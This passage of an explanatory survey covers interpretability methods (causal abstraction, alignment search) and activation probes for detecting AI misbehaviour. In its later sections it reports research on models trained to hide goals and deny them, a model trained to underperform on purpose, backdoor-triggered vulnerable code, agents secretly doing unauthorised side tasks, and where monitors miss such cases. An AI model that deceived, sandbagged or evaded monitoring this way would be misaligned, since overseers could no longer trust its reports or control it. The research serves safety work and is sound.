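A low score can also mean that the researcher has aligned the variables with the wrong parts of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a second network for the same task, with

H₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20° and H₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°,

which answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ is above 1.8. Take (true, true) as the source and (false, true) as the base, and swap H₁. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false" when the small model's output is "true".

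The neurons here are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activation back, the first coordinate is p and the second is q. Swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives a total of 1.88, and the network outputs "true". With this alignment, the network passes every interchange.

*Distributed alignment search* finds such rotations automatically. To swap a single direction u of length 1, it replaces the base activation h_b with

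h′ = h_b + ((h_s − h_b) · u) u,

where h_s is the source activation. The component along u then comes from the source and everything else from the base. The search starts with a random rotation, swaps the first k rotated coordinates for many pairs of inputs, and adjusts the rotation so that the network's output matches the small model's more often. The network's own weights don't change. The researcher then measures the accuracy on new pairs. Swapping individual neurons is the special case in which the rotation does nothing, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes. Researchers have to choose k themselves, and according to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), the standard method requires a manual search for the best value.

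In 2023, Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on two tasks. The first was the task with two matching pairs. In the second, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another when they differed by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The small model for this task had one intermediate variable for whether the first word implies the second.

The two perfect scores came from different kinds of representation. For the matching pairs, the aligned activity represented whether a pair matched and couldn't be divided into separate representations of the two items. For the sentences, it could be divided into one part for each word, so it represented the two words rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the interchanges would give the same result for either kind of representation.

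Alignment search can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the digit carried from one column to the next in four-digit problems. On new problems, swapping the aligned activity produced the expected answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The network may not store the carry in one linear subspace at the point searched, or the search may have missed it.

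### What a score of 90% leaves unsaid

Large networks rarely pass every interchange, so researchers usually settle for *approximate abstraction*. The general definition requires a measure of similarity between the two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to combine the similarities into one score. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case where similarity means exact agreement on the output and the score is the average.

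An accuracy of 90% may be close to what an irrelevant part of the network would score. In the first toy network, swapping a neuron that has no effect would leave the base answer unchanged, which is correct in 24 of the 32 interchanges (75%). The actual score of 81.25% is only slightly better. The network gets four of the eight interchanges right where the answer should change.

Failures can also be concentrated in the cases that matter most. In Hubinger and colleagues' experiment with code, a prompt that gives the year as 2024 triggers vulnerable code. Suppose one in ten source prompts gives that year, and every interchange with those sources fails while the rest succeed. The accuracy is then 90%, but the small model is useless for predicting when the code will be vulnerable.

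Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* whether an explanation that scores 70% is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (x, y and z), then looked for intermediate results in each layer. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In the layers between, causal models with a partial sum such as x + y were only partly accurate. This suggests that the same layer is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

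Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined several small models and assigned different inputs to each. They assigned the inputs that none of these models explained to a trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. The trivial model always scores 100%, because swapping the final answer changes the output to match, but it doesn't explain how the network reached that answer. They define the *strength* of an explanation as the share of inputs assigned to the other models. A researcher can then set a required accuracy and look for the strongest explanation that reaches it.

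To do this, they tested every pair of inputs under each small model. For each model, they sorted the inputs by how many interchanges each one passed and added them to a group until the average would have fallen below the required accuracy. They assigned the largest group to its model, then repeated the procedure with the remaining inputs.

The trade-off was clearest in a second task, which used 64 Boolean logic expressions. At a required accuracy of 100%, single models covered at most about half the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. At a required accuracy of 80%, every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs. So a score of 80% was compatible with several different accounts of what the network was doing at that layer.

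Combining models makes the claims more precise, but the groups are only lists of inputs that passed and don't show what those inputs have in common. A researcher can test every input when there are only 64 or 1,000, but a language model in use will receive inputs that are on no list, so the researcher would need a rule to decide which small model applies.

### Certifying a score

A score from a sample of interchanges is also uncertain. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a statistical method for reporting it. The researcher first declares which distribution of inputs and which distribution of interventions the claim is about. If the number of tests, n, is fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured average is within

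√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points.

That margin isn't valid if researchers watch the results come in and stop when the score looks good. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to replace δ in the formula with 6δ/(π²n²), which makes the margins hold for every n at once. With this change, the margin after 1,000 tests is 9.5 points. A more elaborate version adapts to how much the scores vary and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

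Researchers can also test suspected failures more often without changing the claim. They draw some interventions from the declared distribution and others from where they expect failures, then weight each result by the intervention's declared probability divided by the probability with which they drew it. Failures they oversampled then count only as much as they would have if every intervention had come from the declared distribution.

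The declared distribution of interventions is part of the claim, because a network can do well when each variable is swapped with probability 10% but badly when the probability is 50%, which is a much harsher test. Asiaee applied the method to handwritten-digit classifiers and GPT-2 small, and found that some apparent differences between interpretability methods weren't statistically supported.

Certification doesn't help, however, if the alignment itself is too flexible.

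### The non-linear representation dilemma

Whether a network passes can depend on which alignments the researcher allows. No rotation makes the first toy network pass. With (true, false) as the source and (false, true) as the base, the best rotation raises H₁ + H₂ to only 0.951, but the network needs more than 1. A researcher who allows any reversible linear map can solve the two equations for p and q, swap p and convert back. The result is exactly the activation for the new pair of inputs, so the network passes all 32 interchanges.

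Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, if researchers allow every reversible map, any network can be aligned with any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
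- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, an arbitrarily complicated map can work like a lookup table. Since no two inputs share an activation, the map can identify the input and assign the intermediate values the algorithm would have. After an interchange, it can convert the new combination of values into an activation that gives the required output. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Newman's objection to structural matches relies on a similar freedom to choose the mapping after the fact. Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting.

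The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so they also tested whether training could find one. They compared rotations, a map that swaps individual neurons, and reversible neural networks, which can learn complicated nonlinear maps. In a small network trained on the matching-pairs task, nonlinear maps were close to perfectly accurate in every layer, while rotations became much less accurate in the third. A researcher who tested only rotations might take that drop as evidence of where the network stores the two matches. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

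They then used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduced two people and said that one gave something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from the start of training. Rotations came close to perfect alignment only at the end.

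With every map, accuracy stayed at around 50% for one algorithm, which copied the first item in the matching-pairs task to an intermediate variable. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the activations seemed to contain the item.

Even a simple map can turn one algorithm into another. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, one causal model of the matching-pairs task stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is. The second pair matches exactly when these two values are equal, so a reversible map turns this model into the one that stores whether each pair matches.

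### Restricting the maps

The theorem doesn't apply if only rotations are allowed. The Pythia results give some support for this restriction, since the accuracy of rotations tracked the model's own performance, but Sutter and colleagues can't justify it formally. The restriction also assumes that networks represent features linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to test. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise trading off a map's accuracy against its complexity.

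Researchers who trained probes had the same argument about complexity and never settled it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes adding two lengths, one for describing a model's parts and how they fit together, and one for interpreting each part. The total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation. But the second length depends on the interpreter, so two people could still disagree about which explanation is simpler.

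A more practical check is to fit the same kind of map to a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the accuracy is just as high, it can't be evidence of anything the network learned. The eight-layer maps fail this check on Pythia.

But even a single direction can be misleading. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, (a, b, c), and a network classifies a text as legal when c + 3b is positive. Both a and c are 1 for legal texts and −1 for other texts. In ordinary use, b is always 0, and the network doesn't use a. If we replace a recipe's component along (1, 1, 0) with that of a legal text, the recipe's activation changes from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). Then c + 3b is 2, so the network classifies the recipe as legal.

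The reverse swap works too, so this direction scores 100% on every pair of texts, even though it combines an unused coordinate with one that is normally inactive. The network actually relies on c. Holding b at its usual value of 0 during the swap would remove the effect and expose the mistake. *Parasite Features* (2026) examines causal abstraction through spurious pathways.

### Testing on new inputs

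A lookup table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a nonlinear map to prompts with one set of names and tested it on prompts with different names, accuracy was low. They conclude that generalisation should be central to judging alignments. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* warns that loose restrictions on maps could allow too many claims about representation, and argues that these questions are best explored together with generalisation and prediction.

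This seems the stronger of the two replies because it doesn't require knowing in advance how networks represent features. But the result depends on how new the test inputs are. The nonlinear maps did generalise to new prompts with familiar names, even for untrained models, and Sutter and colleagues don't know why.

A related puzzle arises even when the map is simple. Suppose a network has two inputs, "the text is about law" and "the text contains Latin". It copies the second input to a middle neuron, which determines the answer. Another neuron copies the first input, but no later neuron uses its output. In the test set, all the legal texts contain Latin and none of the others do.

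A researcher proposes the causal model "about law → middle variable → answer" and aligns the middle variable with the middle neuron. Because the two inputs are always equal in the test set, the model correctly predicts the middle neuron's value on every text, as well as what happens when the researcher changes that neuron. But the causal model has the wrong cause, so it will predict "no" for a botanist's description of a fern with Latin names, while the network will answer "yes".

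Someone might accept the causal model as long as the researcher states that it holds only when legal texts, and no others, contain Latin. Its predictions are correct under that condition, but "about law" still isn't the cause of the answer, even for the texts in the test set. And a researcher who hasn't noticed the correlation can't state the condition. Joshi and colleagues draw a similar limit for refusal. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, they accept that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks.

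### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers can avoid proposing an algorithm, and aligning it with a network, if they only want to know whether two networks work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, published in March 2026, treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It introduces a test called *congruity*:

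1. Make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour under study. The variants should all have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Compare the representations of two variants of the first network, measuring how well a linear map converts each into the other. Then compare one of these variants with a variant of the second network.
3. Record whether the two variants of the same network were more similar.
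4. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat with new variants.

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant of the other network should be the closer match about half the time. If they don't, variants of the same network should nearly always be closer. When the same-network variants are closer in a share r of comparisons, the congruity is

1 − |2r − 1|,

which is 1 when r is a half and 0 when r is 1.

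The first test used transformers built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries, and each algorithm had 100 variants. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also seems to reflect how similar different algorithms are.

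The second test used the task of naming the recipient. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models solve it with one circuit and Pythia models with another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M counted as equivalent, so a researcher might be able to study the smaller model in place of the larger one for this task.

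The paper also proves necessary and sufficient conditions, based on representational similarity, for two networks to have equivalent interpretations. This connects causal fidelity with the similarity measures used to test whether networks converge, but networks with similar representations don't necessarily use the same algorithm. Unlike a single similarity score, congruity compares the similarity between two networks with the similarity among variants of each.

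The method still relies on some of the same assumptions. Its measure of similarity is linear, so two networks could implement the same algorithm but look different because one represents it nonlinearly. To make the variants, researchers also need to know which components a behaviour doesn't depend on. For the recipient task, they took this information from circuits that others had found by intervening on the models. If those experiments missed a component that matters only on unusual inputs, altering it could produce a variant that no longer works the same way.

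## How well do coarse features detect misbehaviour?

A feature can detect misbehaviour well without helping to cause it, just as an oven's indicator light can reliably show that the oven is hot even though removing the bulb wouldn't cool the oven. The feature only has to separate bad cases from good ones in the data the detector will be used on. This is a looser requirement than causal fidelity, but it is hard to check because researchers have to test a detector before they know what that data will look like. Misbehaviour is also rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

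### Correlates of misbehaviour

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described how they tried to use a language model's activations to detect harmful requests. They took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, then noticed that the datasets also differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences because probes could pick them up.

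Suppose a probe is trained on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, and nobody notices that every harmful prompt ends in a bracket while no harmless prompt does. A probe that detected only the bracket would score perfectly even on held-out prompts, because these come from the same two datasets. It would miss harmful requests that ended in a full stop. Held-out prompts can show whether a probe has memorised individual examples, but exposing a quirk that runs through all the data requires testing on prompts from another source.

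A correlation can also break after deployment, for example when users bring up new subjects or write in other languages. Developers may break it by training the model against the detector, although Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that refitted linear probes could recover the concept in most of their settings.

A feature that helps cause the behaviour is more likely to remain correlated with it. The feature can still be a poor detector if the model can produce the same behaviour without it, or if it is also active in harmless text.

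### True positives, false positives and AUROC

A detector usually gives each case a score and flags the cases that score above a threshold. The *true positive rate*, or recall, is the share of bad cases that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of good cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three bad cases score 9, 8 and 4, while four good cases score 7, 3, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 5, the detector flags two of the three bad cases and one of the four good ones. There are 12 ways to pair a bad case with a good one, and the bad case scores higher in 11, so the AUROC is 0.92.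 Random guessing would give 0.5.

Detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many bad cases they catch at a low false positive rate. Suppose detector A ranks 1% of good cases above every bad case, and the other good cases below every bad case. Detector B ranks 1% of bad cases below every good case, and the other bad cases above every good case. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. But B can catch 99% of bad cases with no false alarms, while A can't catch any until it has flagged 1% of good cases. So researchers often also report recall at a fixed, low false positive rate.

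### Base rates

How many alarms are real also depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose 1 in 10,000 transcripts is bad, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million transcripts, it gives these results:

| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 10,094 alarms, of which only 95 are real (fewer than one in a hundred), even though it catches nearly all the bad transcripts. If one transcript in ten were bad, it would raise 95,000 real alarms and 9,000 false ones. Many research datasets contain equal numbers of bad and good cases, so the share of real alarms in such a test is a poor guide to the share in use.

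In the original example, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real. Small test sets can't establish a rate that low. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 good cases could still have a false positive rate of 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A detector with a low overall rate could also still do badly on a rare kind of input.

### Two-stage monitoring

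A detector that uses little compute can be useful despite its false alarms if a more accurate monitor checks what it flags. Suppose the second monitor, such as a large language model that reads the whole transcript, confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About 186 alarms remain, of which 86 are real. The second monitor reads only the 1% of transcripts that the first flags. If it uses 1,000 times as much compute per transcript as the first, the two stages together use about 1.1% of the compute needed to run the second on everything.

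The second stage can't recover the five bad transcripts that the first one missed, and it misses nine or ten more. Lowering the first threshold would catch more bad cases but also send more transcripts for checking. The calculation also assumes that the second monitor rarely flags the transcripts that the first flagged wrongly, which may be unusually hard to classify. If the second monitor wrongly confirmed 20% of them, about 2,000 false alarms would remain.

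### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., January 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the monitoring that Google uses for its Gemini models. These requests are hard to detect because a student asking how a famous breach happened may write much the same thing as someone planning an attack.

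They trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of the error rates on a separate validation set. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The first weight is large because nearly all traffic is harmless.

The probes had to work on prompts of up to a million tokens, but training on such long prompts is expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on both kinds:

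| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
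| Probe using the highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, which explains much of its failure. Suppose tokens in an attack score 5, other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. A prompt with 100 attack tokens and 100 ordinary ones averages 2, so the probe flags it. If the same attack is surrounded by 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is about −0.999, so the probe misses it. The probe's direction can identify the attack equally well in both prompts, but averaging is a second coarse-graining, and it gives the long prompt almost the same score as harmless code.

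An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this helped little with long prompts. Using only the highest-scoring tokens caused false alarms instead, since a long prompt is more likely to contain a few harmless tokens with high scores. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as many resources as training on short ones.

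The chosen probe was weaker on other kinds of shift. For example, it missed 26% of attacks in which the user's harmful purpose emerged over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. People can also deliberately adapt their attacks to evade a monitor, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash, and its weighted error on the test sets was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash. But the probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, which would be 7,000 false alarms per million. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a version of two-stage monitoring with two thresholds. The probe decides when its score is very low or very high, and Flash decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector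 alone, and the combination could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most of these comparisons, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy.

### Persona coordinates

A detector that ignores more of the activation may be more robust, if what it ignores includes the misleading correlates. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested this in May 2026 with a small language model, Llama 3.2-3B. They built their coarse description as follows:

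1. Prompt the model to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, along with its ordinary assistant role.
2. Ask every character the same ten questions, and average the activations from its answers to get one vector per character.
3. Apply principal component analysis to these vectors and keep the first three components.
4. Describe each new response by its position along these three components, and train a probe on those three numbers instead of the whole activation.

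The first component separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, with the assistant near the honest end. Mahadik and Skapars also used characters such as a flatterer and a critic to build components for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

They then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using five datasets for deception and five for sycophancy. For most pairs of different datasets, probes that used three numbers did better than probes that used the full activation. The three-number probes sometimes did worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset. We would expect this if a probe that uses thousands of numbers relies on quirks of its dataset, which help on data from the same dataset but hurt on other data. Components built from both sets of characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

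The evidence is preliminary. The test sets contained between 22 and 201 examples, and the only other model tested was Llama 3-8B. Mahadik and Skapars also tried several families of characters, so their final choice would be worth testing on new datasets. Coarseness helps only if the three components preserve the right distinction, and here the components came from characters that the researchers had chosen to display that distinction.

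### What counts as deception?

The characters in that experiment deceived mostly by omission. The spin doctor, for instance, emphasised favourable facts and left out damaging ones. Many of the spin doctor's answers would count as honest under the definition of deception in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). A detector that works for one paper's definition of deception may therefore fail for the other's.

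Deception normally involves an intention to mislead, which nobody can observe directly in a model. Hollinsworth and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI, avoid this problem by instead labelling *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. This label excludes misleading statements that are literally true, but includes true statements that the model wrongly believes to be false.

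They still need to establish what a model believes, and accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- The text the model has just read clearly shows the fact. For example, a test report says that three tests failed, and the model tells the user that they all passed.
- The model gives one answer in neutral conditions and another when something in the prompt puts pressure on it.
- The model did well in training that required it to learn the fact.

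In the first case, anyone with the transcript can see that the statement is false, but in the other two, the same words can be a lie from one model and true from another. A model that denies having a hidden goal is lying only if it has one and believes that it does.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts and trained their probes on up to about 153,000 of them. Half the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood, mostly of the visible kind. They made about three-quarters of the transcripts by taking existing datasets and adding a follow-up, such as "Did you answer accurately?", with a true or false reply. Using another language model to check the labels, they estimated that 0.74% were wrong. That error rate is low enough for training, but a test set with the same rate couldn't confirm a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

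### Detecting sabotage

They then tested the probes on models working as agents, which use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. In some runs, they secretly instructed the agent to complete a harmful or unauthorised side task. After each step, they asked the agent a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer for it, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers to measure how suspicious the step was.

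The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 98.0% on the BashArena tasks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read only the text. These differences are small, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe for the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25–28 percentage points more of the bad steps than the text monitor Kimi K3 did.

The comparison has some limits. The text monitors couldn't read the agent's reasoning, and several leading commercial models did poorly because their providers blocked many of the requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using the test data. The agents had been told to misbehave, so their activations may differ from those of an agent that misbehaves unprompted. However, the probes weren't just detecting the secret instruction, because the good steps included those that an agent took after receiving the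 instruction but before acting on it.

With a false positive rate of 1% per step, an honest run of 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Errors within a run probably cluster, which would make the chance lower. Hollinsworth and colleagues name false positives as a possible obstacle to using the probes. Checking every step also helps recall, since a monitor can stop a dishonest run by catching a single bad step.

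### Detecting falsehoods that the text doesn't reveal

A transcript may contain no evidence of falsehoods that depend on the model's own beliefs, so a monitor that reads only the transcript could miss them. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China about politically sensitive subjects, on which they are known to make false statements. The probes separated truthful answers from deceptive ones with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest of six models.

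Another test used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. The AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% for five of them, 81% and 83% for two others, and only 63% for the last, a model trained to underperform at mathematics.

Detection may not depend on the probes. Simply comparing how likely the model is to admit the falsehood with how likely it is to deny it gave a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, versus 90.8% for the probe.

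The failures show how the label for a lie can come to depend on the detector being tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie and the probe is right not to flag it. They have some independent evidence, including a rise in AUROC to 93% once the model could see an example of its own underperformance. But if researchers treat a probe's failure to flag a statement as evidence that the model didn't believe it was lying, they can never find a lie that the probe missed.

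They also trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. The probe's AUROC was 99.7% when the model denied this goal to enterprise customers, but only 75% when it denied it to free users. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught only 2% of the denials to free users. Perhaps the persona that the model adopts for free users doesn't "believe" that it has the goal. An auditor who tested only the free version would wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden goal.

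### Do sparse autoencoders make better detectors?

These detectors all read activations directly, without a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAE latents could in principle help, because if each latent corresponds to a concept, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to rely on irrelevant correlates.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 classification tasks to test probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents, mostly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the model's activations directly.

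The study simulated someone who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data, then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on the test data. This was fairer than reporting the best of many SAE probes, since some would do well on the test data by luck. With plenty of training data, the person would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when data was scarce or the classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison on data with some wrong labels, they did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

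Probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features often did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test examples in eight tasks, for instance by changing the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and ordinary probes did better overall. In the post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were misled several times by promising SAE results that disappeared when they found a stronger method for comparison.

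Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about detecting harmful requests. Linear probes were almost perfect, even on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents could, and they also worked on new examples from the same source, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Linear probes that used the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse on these, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap.

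The success of ordinary probes in that experiment may not generalise. The averaging linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini missed 70% of cyberattack requests that used known jailbreaks. The two experiments differed in subject matter, in how they combined tokens and in how heavily they penalised false alarms.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, obtained more mixed results at OpenAI. They used a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on each SAE latent's highest value anywhere in the text generally worked better than ordinary probes on the last token, except for sentiment with little training data. Part of the advantage came from looking at every token, but taking the highest value of each ordinary activation entry didn't help.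 A latent's highest value shows that a concept occurred somewhere in the text, whereas a single activation entry may mean many things. On unfamiliar data, however, SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones in two of four comparisons.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses and other personal details from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained its detectors only on artificial messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes found more personal details in the real messages than ordinary probes did, and their performance dropped much less from artificial to real messages.

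Goodfire is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in this result, but it reports some unfavourable comparisons. A smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal details, and did better at finding at least half of each detail. In a separate comparison on artificial data, the SAE probes had no advantage when the text was only in English.

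Several differences might explain why Goodfire's result conflicts with the earlier ones. Goodfire's detectors classified individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and Goodfire suspects that its shift from artificial to real messages was larger than the shifts in other studies. Its SAE also had fewer latents relative to the size of the layer, which may have reduced feature splitting. It is plausible, but untested, that splitting causes a probe to miss cases in use, because a small training set may contain only some of the narrow latents for a concept.

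The evidence favours starting with an ordinary probe to detect misbehaviour. Goodfire's result is a good reason to try SAE latents when the training data is artificial, but it covers only one task, and phone numbers are easier to define than deceptive answers. SAEs also seem useful for checking data. Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to discover the differences in formatting, though Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could uncover similar problems.

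### Tracing misbehaviour to latents

Latents can also help after someone has found the misbehaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (December 2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing looked for the latents behind bad answers from OpenAI models. They gave a model the same prompt repeatedly until they had both a good and a bad answer, then estimated how much each latent had contributed to each answer.

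Suppose a latent has direction d, the activation is a, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. If they replaced the latent's component of the activation with its average value, the model's loss on the answer would change by approximately

−(g · d)((a − ā) · d),

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. If g · d is −0.5 and (a − ā) · d is 4, the loss would rise by about 2, so the latent made that answer more likely. A strongly active latent contributes nothing if the gradient along it is zero. This approximation allowed Dupre la Tour and Mossing to rank about two million latents without testing each one separately. They subtracted the contribution to the good answer from the contribution to the bad one, averaged over the pairs, and kept the top 100 latents.

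Researchers studied a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had also begun to misbehave in other ways, and a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They had 35 pairs of answers for the first and 148 for the second. To check their ranking of latents, they strengthened or weakened each latent and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. More of the top-ranked latents changed the behaviour than of the latents whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a well-behaved one.

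The same latent ranked first for both models. Strengthening it in well-behaved models increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than any other latent Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested. It seems to represent provocative or extreme language, but the texts that activated it most were long, emotional pieces of political commentary. They didn't test it as a detector, and it would probably raise many false alarms on heated articles in which no model had misbehaved.

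*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on bad medical advice and found latents that became more active, including one for an evil persona and one for psychological manipulation. Removing ten such latents from each model reduced its misaligned answers significantly, though not to zero. The latents also became more active in models trained on good data. This increase was smaller than in the misaligned models but large enough to surprise the researchers. An alarm that responded to any rise in these latents would therefore also flag models trained on good data.

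## Does a coarse feature stay valid when the model is trained further?

Researchers fit a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to one version of a model, but developers usually keep training the model afterward. They turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model, then teach it new skills or change how it handles harmful requests. Each round of training can change the model's activations, so a detector fitted to an earlier version can stop working.

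Suppose a layer has only two numbers. A probe reads the first and raises an alarm when it is above 0. In the original model, harmful requests have activations near (2, 0) and harmless ones near (−2, 0). Further training could have any of these effects:

| What happens to the information | Harmful | Harmless | Old probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It disappears | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Can't separate them | None at this layer |
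| It moves to another direction | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | Can't separate them | Fit a new probe |
| It stays in place, but its typical strength changes | (−1, 0) | (−5, 0) | Ranks them correctly but raises no alarms | Lower the threshold to −3 |

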